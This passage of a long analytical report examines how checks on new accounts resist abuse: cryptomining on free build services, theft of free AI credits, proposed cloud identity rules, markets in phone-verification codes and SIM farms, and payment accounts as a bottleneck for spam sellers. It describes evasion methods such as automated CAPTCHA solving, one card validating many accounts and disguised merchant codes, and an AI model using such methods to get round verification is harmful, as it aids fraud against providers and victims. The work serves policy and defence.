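Every dollar the miner earned therefore used up about $750 of computing. Sysdig based this on what GitHub charged paying customers, so GitHub's own cost was presumably lower, but even at a tenth of that price, each dollar earned would have used up about $75 of computing. A small cost per account should be enough to stop this kind of mining, because a check that cost the miner ten cents per account would cancel five months of that account's earnings.

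Other estimates of miners' income are higher. LayerCI estimated that one miner earned $2.50 a month from each copy of a mining program running on a rival build service. The miner appeared to live in Vietnam, where LayerCI reckoned 60 copies would bring in as much as a full-time job. Another miner made $77 a month at the coin's peak price by using four build services at once. Higher coin prices in 2021 and the limit of about 33 hours a month on a free GitHub account probably explain much of the gap with Sysdig's figure.

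*Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searched public code and build logs for the addresses of miners' wallets and mining pools. It found 1,974 cases on 11 major build services, some of which had lasted up to 33 months. Together the miners earned more than $20,000 a month, or roughly $10 per case each month. The search would have missed miners who hid those addresses.

Li and colleagues also designed a defence that inserts short delays into every build. The delays hurt mining programs most because these programs must finish a series of tasks on time. In tests, mining became unprofitable, while 94.3% of ordinary builds slowed by less than 10%. The defence needs no information about the customer.

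A low price does not always keep miners out. An engineer at the build service CodeShip told The Record that miners sometimes paid for its cheap accounts and ran them at full capacity, because this cost much less than renting servers from Amazon. A flat fee has the same weakness as a free trial if the customer can use far more computing than the fee covers.

### The PurpleUrchin operation

Sysdig made its estimates while investigating an operation it named PurpleUrchin. By October 2022 it had found more than 30 accounts at GitHub, 900 at the build service Buddy and 2,000 at Heroku, which hosts web applications. The operators had automated almost everything, from opening the accounts to starting the mining programs. The coins they mined, such as Tidecoin, were worth so little that Sysdig wondered whether the operation was a rehearsal for something more ambitious.

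Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a follow-up, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, in January 2023. The report draws on more than 250 gigabytes of data from the operation. It attributes PurpleUrchin to a group based in South Africa, traces its activity back to August 2019, and counts more than 130,000 accounts, of which 100,723 were at Heroku.

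At its peak in November 2022, the group was opening three to five GitHub accounts a minute, using software that filled in the sign-up forms and solved the CAPTCHAs. At that rate, it could have opened the roughly 30,000 accounts outside Heroku within a week, so either the peak was short or Unit 42 saw only some of the accounts.

Unit 42 also found accounts with unpaid balances, which it concluded the group had opened with fake or possibly stolen card details. One of the largest balances was $190, though Unit 42 suspects that others were much larger. The miners therefore got more computing by passing a card check with a bad card than a free allowance would have given them.

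Nobody has published the group's total income. If each of the 130,000 accounts had earned 2 cents, the total would be $2,600, but many accounts may have lasted longer than a month, and other providers' allowances differed from GitHub's. The group presumably earned more than $2,600, since it kept going for more than three years. Most of the work was automatic, so even a small income would have been worthwhile.

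### Approval rules and the end of free plans

Some miners hid mining code in changes they proposed to other people's GitHub projects, knowing that GitHub would test the changes automatically. GitHub (2021) responded by requiring a project member to approve the first test of any new contributor's changes. It also began penalising the account that sent the code instead of the project that received it.

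This restricted newcomers to a project, but anyone with a new account could still run mining code in their own project without approval, as PurpleUrchin did the following year. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, acknowledged in TechBeacon that proposed changes weren't the main way miners took computing from GitHub. He added that miners were also stealing engineers' time, since they found a way around each new detection method.

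GitHub (2026) introduced a broader check in July. If a build in a public project looks malicious, GitHub now holds it until someone with write access approves it while logged in to the website. A miner could presumably approve their own builds, but doing so for thousands of accounts would add labour that 2 cents a month can't pay for.

Docker, which stores and builds packaged software, first tried closing miners' accounts. According to Docker (2021), build hours reached twice their usual level in April, and Docker had closed about 10,000 accounts by the end of that month. About 2,200 more miners appeared the next week. Docker ended free automated builds on 18 June.

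Heroku kept its free plans longer, but in August its *Next Chapter* (2022) announced that they would end on 28 November because staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. PurpleUrchin's 100,723 accounts give some idea of the scale of the problem.

Neither Docker nor Heroku has published figures on abuse after its change. Ending a free service must have stopped most abuse of that service, but it may not have reduced mining overall. PurpleUrchin's GitHub accounts multiplied in November, the month Heroku's free plans ended, but this is weak evidence that the group moved from one service to the other. The plans ended only two days before the end of the month, and Sysdig had exposed the operation in late October, which could also have made the group change its methods.

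In February 2021 Microsoft stopped giving open-source projects free builds on Azure and directed them to GitHub, which it also owns and where more staff were working on detection. Any miners who followed would at least have faced a better-prepared provider.

### GitLab's card requirement

GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, kept its free builds but required new free users to supply a valid credit or debit card from 17 May 2021 (GitLab, 2021). It tested each card with a one-dollar authorisation that it didn't collect. Existing users, paying customers and members of its education and open-source programmes were exempt. Anyone could also avoid the check by running builds on their own computer.

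The requirement helped at first, but by September mining was increasing again. GitLab's *Help Trust and Safety mitigate crypto-abuse*, a staff proposal, explains that some miners were using one card to validate many accounts, and that GitLab hadn't kept the information it needed to connect those accounts. It proposes recording each card's type and last four digits and the time of the check, so that GitLab could use one abusive account to find the others. It estimates that the work would take one engineer about a month.

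Even a stolen card costing several dollars would add less than a cent per account if it validated a thousand accounts. Identity checks on people who buy domains in bulk have the same weakness, because one check can cover many domains. Neither GitLab's announcement nor the proposal includes numbers, so it's impossible to say how much mining the card requirement prevented.

The only before-and-after figure GitLab has published is for a different safeguard. On 29 April 2022, it began scoring the risk of each login and requiring an extra test for about 10% of them. GitLab (2022) reported in August that the number of accounts it blocked had fallen by more than 40%. That may well reflect less abuse, but the figure includes spammers' accounts, and GitLab could also have been catching a smaller share of abusive accounts. Cryptocurrency prices also fell sharply that spring, which would have reduced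 mining even without the extra test.

GitLab has since moved to a tiered system. According to GitLab's *Identity verification*, everyone confirms an email address, medium-risk customers also confirm a phone number, and high-risk customers must add a card. This spares most newcomers the card check, but it depends on GitLab correctly judging who is risky. According to GitLab's *Instance Resiliency*, the company keeps many details of its anti-abuse work confidential so that abusers can't study them. This may be one reason outsiders have so little data.

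### What a card check proves

A one-dollar authorisation shows that a bank approved a small charge to that card at that moment, but not that the customer owns the card or that the bank will approve a larger charge later. *Free trial abuse*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, lists cards that fail when the trial ends among the common forms of abuse. A card also doesn't identify a unique person, since one customer can have several and virtual cards make new numbers easy to get.

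The check is still useful if the provider keeps a record of the card, because it can limit how many accounts share one card and close all of those accounts at once. The bank usually knows who holds the card even if the provider doesn't, which gives investigators somewhere to start, although a stolen card would lead them to the victim.

A valid card shouldn't entitle a new customer to unlimited credit. PurpleUrchin could leave a provider with an unpaid $190 bill only because the provider had supplied the computing before collecting any money. The provider could have capped the account at a few dollars until the first payment cleared. Providers can also require payment in advance, which prevents unpaid bills, although the owner of a stolen card can still have the charge reversed. In January 2022 GitLab dropped the card check for builds on accounts with unused minutes that the customer had bought.

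Card checks also don't protect free access that customers get in other ways. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) describes miners who enrolled in free courses on the education site Coursera. The courses included free access to Google's cloud and its AI platform, which the miners used to mine cryptocurrency.

### What students and hobby projects lost

GitLab's card rule most affected students and others without a card. They could still store code and work on projects, but they couldn't test their code on GitLab's servers. Those who had a suitable computer and knew how to set it up could run builds there instead. Trial customers without a card could contact GitLab's sales team, but that is a lot to ask of someone trying out a hobby project.

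Docker ended automated builds for free users, but promised to keep supporting members of its open-source programme and offered everyone else 20% off a subscription. Heroku replaced its free plans with the low-cost ones described in its *Eco and Mini Plans Now Generally Available* (2022). It also deleted accounts that had been inactive for more than a year, along with their stored data. Changelog's *Heroku's "next chapter" doesn't include free plans* (2022) reported that Heroku was starting a programme for students and nonprofits and would give credits to selected open-source projects.

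Such programmes preserve some free access by checking a student's or project's status instead of a card. They probably work well for university students, but a teenager learning to program at home has neither a card nor an institution to vouch for them. The providers haven't reported how many such people gave up.

### Theft of free AI credits

AI companies now give new customers free tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. Thieves open accounts to collect the tokens, then use or resell them. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports that Stripe detected 6.2 times as many abusive free trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, an increase driven largely by attacks on AI companies.

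Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, said that one in six new customers of AI firms is a token thief (Roberts, 2026, *Stripe CEO Patrick Collison says a wave of token theft*). In Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent Native World*, a Stripe executive gives a figure of about 7%, but this covers only people who repeatedly open new accounts. Stripe sells a tool for blocking abusive trials, so it benefits from concern about the problem. Still, providers have independently found the abuse serious enough to withdraw offers. GitHub stopped new trials of Copilot Pro, its AI coding assistant, on 10 April and paused existing ones three days later, but kept a more limited free plan (GitHub, 2026).

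Stolen AI tokens are probably much more valuable to a thief than stolen build time. Over two months, Stripe blocked more than 550,000 risky trials at four AI companies and estimated that this saved them $4.4 million, or about $8 per trial. A miner recovers about a seventh of a cent from each dollar of build time, but a buyer of stolen tokens gets the same product that the AI company sells. If a thief could resell $8 of tokens for $2 (an invented price), each account would be worth about 100 times as much as a month of mining at GitHub, so the thief could buy accounts or card details that would be too expensive for a miner.

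Thieves also use up tokens much faster. Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, told Roberts that they use AI agents to consume a trial's allowance within minutes, before any employee can investigate. Suspending the account afterwards saves very little, so the company has to set a small allowance at the start or identify the thief at sign-up.

Stripe's tool tries to do the latter by scoring details such as the customer's device, email domain and card history. Sands said that after one company blocked fraudulent accounts, the share of its potential customers who paid rose from 1 in 25 to 1 in 3. If every paying customer stayed, the company must have turned away about 88 of every 100 applicants. That is far more than one in six, so either this company had unusually many fraudulent applicants or the tool also blocked honest people who were unlikely to buy.

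Some startups have ended free trials. Stripe and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase are backing systems that would let customers pay for AI services continuously as they use them, with digital coins tied to the value of an ordinary currency. This would remove the risk of an unpaid bill without requiring an identity check. But a student would need money to try anything, as with Heroku's paid plans.

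### The US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a much stronger check than a card. American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out servers, storage and networks over the internet, would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, as would their foreign resellers. Mondaq (2024) reports that they would have a year to comply once the rule became final. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), the commerce secretary could also grant exemptions and restrict customers from particular countries.

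The proposal would implement a January 2021 presidential order and part of an October 2023 one (Crowell & Moring, *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer*, 2024). The 2021 order responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers and moved on before investigators could trace them. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau behind the proposal, argues that other industries already have similar rules and that identity checks would help providers recognise customers who pose a risk of fraud, theft or support for terrorism.

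Providers would bear much of the cost. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* compares the rule to financial regulation, with extensive compliance programmes and government review of each provider's procedures. A provider also can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some identifying information. Verifying a student in Kenya could easily cost more than a free trial is worth, so some providers might offer trials only to Americans.

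The rule would probably have required identity checks for PurpleUrchin's accounts at American infrastructure providers, because the group was apparently South African and the 2021 order's definition of cloud services includes free trials. Opening accounts every few seconds would have been much harder if each one needed convincing identity documents. But a group willing to use other people's cards might also use other people's identities, or move to a provider outside the United States with no American supplier. China's experience with .cn suggests that abuse can be heavy even where proof of identity is required.

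The proposal appears to have stalled. In February 2026, a public tracker of US regulations still listed no final rule for Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the proposal's official text. This is fairly weak evidence, since such trackers can miss documents. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register continued the national emergency behind the 2021 order and listed that order among the measures taken under it, so the customer checks still have a legal basis. The same notice records that a January 2025 order revoked the October 2023 order that the AI part of the proposal was meant to carry out.

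### Checks on buyers of large amounts of AI computing

The AI part of the proposed rule concerned the largest customers. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains, providers would have had to report foreign transactions that could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim similarly suggested that the US government require identity checks above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to exempt most developers and adjusted as the technology changes.

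Identity checks suit these buyers better than they suit people on free trials. A company training a leading model spends many millions of dollars, so the cost of a thorough check would be negligible, and the provider probably negotiates a contract with it anyway. There are also few such customers, so a provider can realistically examine who owns each company and what it plans to do. Egan and Heim point out that a cloud provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a government can't easily take back chips after a sale.

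A buyer could split its work among several providers or register several companies, so providers would need a way to combine their records. The threshold would also miss small-scale abuse. PurpleUrchin's accounts combined would have fallen far below any threshold designed for training leading AI models, as would an agent that needs only one cheap server to run a phishing site.

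## Phone verification and the market in ready-made accounts

Many websites text a code to anyone opening an account, to confirm that the person controls a working phone number. A criminal can buy a code sent to someone else's phone or an account that has already passed the check. Sellers advertise both openly, so researchers can look up what it costs to get past a particular company's checks. Prices don't depend on what blocklists detect, so they are a useful supplement to counts of malicious domains.

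### Fake Twitter accounts at four cents each

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues tracked 27 merchants who sold fake Twitter accounts through their own websites, hacking forums and freelance job sites. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 accounts between June 2012 and April 2013, usually 1,000 at a time.

The median price of an account was four cents. Merchants delivered 70% of orders within a day, and none raised their price by more than three cents during the study, so Twitter's checks clearly weren't making accounts scarce. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92% of the merchants' attempts failed, but their software could keep trying.

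Accounts with a confirmed email address cost 4.7 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for the rest. Thomas and colleagues describe this as a 56% increase, though the difference is less than two cents. Phone verification seemed to add much more to the price. Merchants advertised Facebook accounts for about 10 cents without it and for 45 cents to $1.50 with it. The researchers had permission to buy only Twitter accounts, so they couldn't test whether the Facebook ones were genuine.

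Merchants also advertised the age of their accounts as a benefit, because Twitter wanted stronger evidence before suspending an established account. They kept accounts in stock for a median of 31 days before sale, and one sold accounts that were nearly a year old. A rule that made new accounts wait a month would therefore have held back only about half of the accounts in the study. The minimum account age proposed to ICANN for bulk domain buyers would have the same weakness if criminals could buy old registrar accounts.

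### How the merchants recovered from a mass suspension

The researchers used the purchased accounts to train a classifier that recognised each merchant's habits, such as how its software made up names and filled in the sign-up form. The classifier identified several million fake accounts from the previous year. Twitter suspended them, and the researchers estimate that this removed 95% of the accounts the 27 merchants had created.

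The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts from ten merchants and found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. One merchant announced on its website that it had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts. Two weeks later the researchers bought another 6,879, of which 54% were already suspended when they arrived, so the merchants had begun to restock.

Advertised prices barely moved, but a buyer cares about the price of an account that works. At the study's median price, that was:

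$0.04 ÷ 0.10 = $0.40 immediately after the suspension

$0.04 ÷ 0.46 ≈ $0.09 two weeks later

The price of a working account therefore rose about tenfold, then fell to roughly twice its old level. The true increase may have been smaller, because merchants often promised to replace accounts that failed.

The suspension seems to have harmed few honest users. Owners requested reinstatement for only 0.08% of the suspended accounts, and Twitter judged that 93% of those requests came from fake accounts too, although these figures leave out honest users who gave up without appealing. But the 27 merchants typically created only 10 to 20% of the accounts that Twitter suspended for spam, so removing all their stock would have left most of the spam accounts in place. The suspension also didn't make new accounts more expensive to create. To raise that cost, the researchers recommended checking for the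 same patterns at sign-up, and began working with Twitter to do so.

### Google's phone checks

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), a follow-up by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, examined Google accounts that had passed a phone check. The researchers bought 4,695 of these accounts over ten months, and Google supplied a random sample of 300,000 that it had disabled for abuse. Merchants charged 8.5 to 50 cents per account, and the more expensive accounts tended to survive longer.

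During the study, the market price fell by 30 to 40%. The main cause was free phone numbers that work over the internet instead of through a SIM card. Criminals could get these in bulk and use each one several times, so solving one CAPTCHA yielded enough numbers for 25 accounts. This method, which no longer works, accounted for 60 to 80% of the phone-verified accounts that Google disabled between October and January. Human solvers charged $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs, so passing the phone check had come to cost almost nothing.

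Merchants presumably kept some of the saving, since their prices didn't fall to almost nothing. The price of an account is therefore only a rough guide to the cost of creating it. But prices fell enough for the researchers to recommend that companies watch these markets for early signs that a check is failing.

Many of the remaining numbers came from India and Indonesia. The researchers suspected that people there were passing the checks by hand, using SIM cards that cost 14 to 42 cents each in bulk. More than 70% of the phone numbers in the data were used for more than one account.

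*Identity Amortization* (2026) uses the study's prices to model how much this reuse saves. A 14-cent SIM card, an email address and a solved CAPTCHA together cost 14.6 cents. If the SIM card verifies five accounts, each account costs about 3.4 cents. Only people who want several accounts benefit from this saving, so limiting each number to one account raises an abuser's costs without affecting most honest users, though it does affect families who share a phone.

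In January, Google blocked the worst of the free numbers. It set a limit of one account per number for other known internet numbers and for numbers from some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. Blocking those companies entirely would have excluded many honest people, since 98% of the Google accounts verified through several of the most abused Indian companies were legitimate.

Prices returned to their previous level. In April, the researchers bought 2,478 more accounts to see how merchants had adapted. The share that used numbers from Bandwidth.com, the American company behind most of the abused internet numbers, had fallen from 80% to 12%. Some merchants were looking for a replacement and using internet phone services that the researchers hadn't seen before. The effect lasted at least three months, possibly much longer. Google (2015) later put the price of 1,000 accounts at around $170,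 which, if current, suggests that prices hadn't collapsed again.

Criminals typically had access to a number for less than an hour, while ordinary users kept theirs for a month or more. A company could therefore send a second code weeks after the first, before an account does anything risky. Account sellers would then have to keep their numbers for longer, which would add to their costs. Honest people who had changed their number would need another way to prove the account was theirs.

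### Tracking the price of a code

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) now tracks these markets daily across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), by Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, introduced the index in *Science*. The index records the price of a text-message code, not of a finished account.

According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors of such codes and ranked the largest by web traffic. They collect prices and stock levels through the vendors' APIs, then weight the average price by the number of codes on offer. The index uses data from only four vendors at a time, which the researchers chose partly because their data were freely available. It therefore describes the open market and wouldn't capture governments' own infrastructure, which they often use to run influence campaigns.

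The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price of a code | Platform | Average price of a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| US | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| UK | $0.10 | X | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify | $0.08 |

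Codes for many large platforms cost about the same as the phone verifications that merchants advertised in 2013 for 10 to 15 cents each in bulk. Passing the phone check itself has not become noticeably more expensive, despite more than a decade of work on fraud detection.

The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require buyers to show photo ID. It doesn't separate the two effects, so the comparison can't show how much an ID rule would raise prices in a country where SIM cards stayed cheap. The effect of China's 2009 restrictions on .cn buyers is hard to isolate for the same reason, because the price of a domain rose at the same time.

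The type of phone number also affects whether verification works. Vendors can cheaply rent thousands of virtual numbers from companies that supply them to businesses, but many platforms recognise and reject these. A number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time, while another vendor's worked more than 90% of the time. If buyers pay for failures too, a ten-cent code costs about 48 cents per verified account from the first vendor and 11 cents from the second. Platforms can therefore raise the real price of an account by rejecting more numbers, even if the advertised price stays the same.

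Verification codes for WhatsApp and Telegram are expensive because users can often see an account's phone number. Someone trying to influence voters in Japan would want Japanese numbers on those services, but could use a Facebook account verified with a Russian number. A country's strict SIM rules therefore protect mainly the services where a local number matters. For other services, an abuser can buy a code from whichever country is cheapest, much as spammers moved from .cn to .ru domains.

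Prices also respond to demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, they rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, probably because influence campaigns were buying accounts. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. A price rise is therefore better evidence that a check works if it follows a change to the check and prices elsewhere stay the same.

### Raids on SIM farms

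A SIM farm is a collection of SIM cards in devices that can receive thousands of codes automatically. On 10 October 2025, European police raided one of the largest known SIM farms in an operation called SIMCARTEL. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025) reports 26 raids and seven arrests. Police seized 1,200 SIM boxes and 40,000 active SIM cards. The network offered numbers from more than 80 countries and paid ordinary SIM owners to receive codes for its customers.

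If those cards had created all 49 million accounts, each would have verified more than 1,200. That is conceivable, since one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, but the network had probably also used up many earlier cards.

In December 2023, Microsoft used a US court order to seize websites run by a group it calls Storm-1152, which it accused of creating about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts for sale. That is many times the SIMCARTEL total, though neither figure measures how many accounts were in use at once.

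The index could help measure what such raids do to supply, because it records stock as well as prices. A lasting fall in stock after 10 October 2025, across many countries and vendors, would suggest that SIMCARTEL had removed capacity that competitors couldn't easily replace. Experience in a similar market suggests that any shortage might be brief. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes how, in December 2018, police seized 15 of the largest services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. Attacks recovered within a few weeks, about as quickly as the Twitter merchants restocked. The trade in SIM cards hasn't ended. In November 2026, 15min's *Rygoje išaiškinta „botų“ ferma* reported the discovery of another farm in Riga, with 4,450 cards.

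Laws against the trade may have a more lasting effect within one country. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors stopped offering Russian codes in September 2025. But vendors based in Russia kept selling codes from other countries, and platforms that accept foreign numbers remained exposed.

Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) reports that the phone company has since helped the National Crime Agency find SIM farms by sharing data in a trial project. Codes from British numbers cost only ten cents on average before the law took effect, so the index should show clearly if enforcement makes these codes scarce.

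### SIM cards and accounts in other people's names

Photo ID rules for SIM cards work only if the IDs are valid and belong to the people using the cards. Pakistan's telecoms regulator blocked 5.8 million mobile subscriptions in the year to mid-2026 (Faisal, 2026, *PTA Blocked 5.8 Million SIMs and 28 Million Fake IMEIs*). About half of them, 2.9 million, were registered to identity cards that the state had cancelled or impounded, or that belonged to people who had died. Some were probably used by relatives who had never updated the registration. Still, 2.9 million is more than 70 times the number of SIM cards seized in SIMCARTEL, so even a small fraction could supply a large SIM farm.

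Criminals can also recruit people to register SIM cards in their own names or someone else's. AsiaOne's *20 people arrested, 42 under probe for fraudulently registering SIM cards* (2026) reports on a Singapore police operation in August against people suspected of registering cards for illegal use. An ID rule gives the police a name to start with, even if someone else used the card. The person who registered it may therefore want more money for the risk of arrest, which is one way an ID rule could raise the price of a code.

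Internet phone companies face the same problem when they check customers' identities themselves. Commsrisk, a site covering telecoms fraud, describes resellers who sell scammers accounts that have already passed a KYC check. Scammers pay far more for these than they would for accounts opened with their own identity details. This premium is evidence that the check works as a barrier, but it also means that someone can get past it reliably enough to make a business of it.

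Buyers who want more than a verification code can buy many kinds of ready-made accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of sellers, lists one that charged $2.10 to $40 for accounts on 11 platforms, including Gmail, LinkedIn and PayPal. Other sellers claimed to offer verified Stripe and Shopify accounts. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2025) found more than 100 new domains advertising verified or aged accounts in a single month. Such accounts are often stolen through hacking or phishing, so the person who passed the original checks may be a victim.

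These are asking prices, and some sellers may be cheating their customers. Even in the Twitter study, merchants resold 6% of the accounts the researchers had bought. But a buyer who pays $40 for an account evidently expects more from it than from a ten-cent code and an empty profile.

Vendors also sell codes for cloud and AI platforms, including Amazon Web Services, Google Firebase and OpenAI, according to COTSI. Anyone reselling access to AI models through free or stolen credit needs a steady supply of accounts, and a phone check adds only the price of a code to each one. A model provider also gains little from banning a reseller's account if the reseller can replace it for a few cents.

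Providers can make codes harder to resell by changing how the check works. In 2026, privacy forum users reported in *Google account registration now requires sending an SMS via phone* that Google had begun asking some new customers to send a text instead of receiving one. They said this blocked services that only pass on incoming codes. Another user pointed out that criminals could still buy ready-made accounts, while people who had used those services to protect their privacy had fewer options.

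### Which abuse a phone check can stop

A phone check adds a roughly fixed cost to each account, so it stops abuse that would earn less than that per account and has little effect on more profitable abuse. The table compares three kinds of abuse using the average prices for British and Japanese codes. It excludes all other costs and assumes that every code works.

| Use of one account | Expected take | After a $0.10 British code | After a $4.93 Japanese code |
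|---|---|---|---|
| Mining on a free build service for a month | $0.02 | −$0.08 | −$4.91 |
| Reselling a stolen AI trial | $2 (invented) | +$1.90 | −$2.93 |
| Fraud that finds one victim per 100 accounts (invented rate) | about $16 | +$15.90 | +$11.07 |

The mining figure is Sysdig's estimate for GitHub, and the fraud figure is based on SIMCARTEL. Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation* links the network to more than 3,200 fraud cases and €4.5 million in losses, or about €1,400 (roughly $1,600) per case. A scammer who used 100 accounts to find each victim would still profit at the Japanese price.

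Even larger sums were involved in a Mumbai case, where police accused three people of supplying fake WhatsApp accounts to investment fraudsters abroad and seized 669 SIM cards. Apraj reports in *Mumbai Cyber Crime* that investigators were tracing a single alleged scam worth 2.23 million rupees, or tens of thousands of dollars. The average WhatsApp code costs about a dollar, which is negligible by comparison.

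The Japanese column applies only if the provider requires a Japanese number. If it accepts numbers from any country, the thief reselling AI trials can buy a British code and keep $1.90. Requiring a Japanese number would exclude most foreign customers, so a provider with customers worldwide would do better to reject virtual numbers and limit how many accounts can share a real one.

Phone checks have even less effect on domain buyers, who can spread the cost of one code over hundreds of domains. This may partly explain why the association INFERMAL found between email or phone checks and low abuse disappeared when the researchers compared individual domains.

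A provider can also reduce what each account is worth to an abuser. If stolen AI credit sells for a quarter of its face value, a thief needs more than 40 cents of credit to profit from a ten-cent verification code. A company could offer 30 cents of free credit after a phone check and more after the customer's first payment clears. That would make reselling the trial unprofitable, but honest newcomers would have much less credit to experiment with before paying.

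## Payment accounts as a bottleneck for spam and criminal hosting

A spammer who loses a domain, a server or an online account can usually buy another the same day. The shops that spammers advertise also need a merchant account, an arrangement with a bank that lets a business take card payments. Two studies of spam between 2010 and 2012 found that sellers had far more trouble replacing these accounts than domains or servers.

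### Tracing spam to the banks

Levchenko and colleagues used software to open the links in the spam they had collected and to group shops whose pages had similar code. They found that shops selling drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 sales networks. A network typically designs the shops, takes the payments and ships the goods, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission.

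The researchers then placed orders with the major networks, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified the bank that collected the money for the seller. Of 120 attempted orders, 76 were approved, and just 13 banks handled them. When networks were weighted by how much spam advertised them, three banks served more than 95% of the trade. That share assumes that all of a network's shops used the same bank, which was almost always true in the test purchases.

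A concentrated supplier is a bottleneck only if it is hard to replace. One registrar, NauNet, had sold almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but there were about 900 other registrars, and many names cost less than a dollar in bulk. The goods came from only 13 suppliers, but the researchers thought others would be easy to find. Few banks, by contrast, would knowingly serve sellers who advertised through spam. Opening an account directly with a bank took days or weeks, and the researchers couldn't find a middleman who would provide one in under five days.

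They kept ordering for another four months. Many networks still used the same bank. Most of those that had switched moved to another of the original 13, and only one new bank appeared.

### What it costs to lose an account

Levchenko and colleagues measure the damage from losing a resource as the price of a replacement plus the income lost while waiting for it. A seller who loses a merchant account may also lose money that the bank is holding. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that banks commonly withhold 10% of a risky merchant's sales for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. The merchant can lose all the withheld money after a complaint of criminal activity.

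A hypothetical shop that sells $5,000 of pills a day would lose about $36, including missed sales, if it took ten minutes to replace a $1 domain. If it had to wait two weeks for a new merchant account, it would miss $70,000 of sales, and its old bank might keep another $90,000. The lost profit would be smaller than the missed sales, since the shop would also save on pills and commissions, but still far greater than the cost of losing a domain.

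The time a seller takes to replace a lost payment account is therefore a better measure of a bottleneck than the number of suppliers. Researchers can also observe it from outside by recording when the account disappears and when the seller can next take a payment.

### Complaints to the card networks

In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines for banks that broke them. Brand owners had also agreed a complaints procedure with the card networks, in which a brand owner buys its own product from a suspected counterfeiter and sends the evidence to the network. The network then identifies the seller's bank and tells it to fix the problem or face fines.

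McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years and completed 429 orders through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, starting in November 2011. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a network that had stopped using an account.

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
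|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks. Complaints seem to have stopped many software sellers altogether, but not drug sellers, who were slightly more likely to keep trading after a complaint than without one. The software result is based on only six accounts, and some sellers may have recognised the researchers and refused their orders. The sellers' own forums provide better evidence. In late November 2011, one software network told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another bank. Soon afterwards, a forum member wrote that all such networks had closed.

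McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. A large software company pursued every network selling its products and complained about each new account, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to take those networks on. Complaints about drugs were less thorough, and the drug market was larger and more profitable. One pharmacy network, PharmCash, lost accounts at two banks, opened a new one at each, lost those after further complaints, and moved to two Chinese banks.

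The study is less precise about waiting times. The researchers say a replacement could take weeks, but they typically ordered from each network once a month, so they would have missed short gaps. They also didn't measure whether spam fell or spammers started advertising something else.

### How the sellers adapted

Many sellers tried to avoid test purchases. Fourteen pharmacy networks phoned new customers before accepting an order, and some asked for a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. These checks drove away real customers too. One spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through.

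Other sellers exploited the complaints procedure, which let brand owners complain only about their own products. Two networks selling pirated software kept their banks by removing the complaining company's programs and continuing to sell other companies' programs. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with its generic equivalent, though customers might not recognise the name.

Sellers also disguised what they were selling. Card payments carry a code for the type of business, and in 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments had the right one. By the last two months of the study, about 70% had a false code, such as one for groceries or cosmetics. One software network took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. Many banks closed such disguised accounts as soon as they learned of them, even without a complaint from a brand owner.

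A few networks offered bank transfers, PayPal or Bitcoin instead. By all accounts these alternatives failed for the software sellers, probably because people looking for cheap software had little reason to learn how to use Bitcoin.

### MaxiDed's servers and finances

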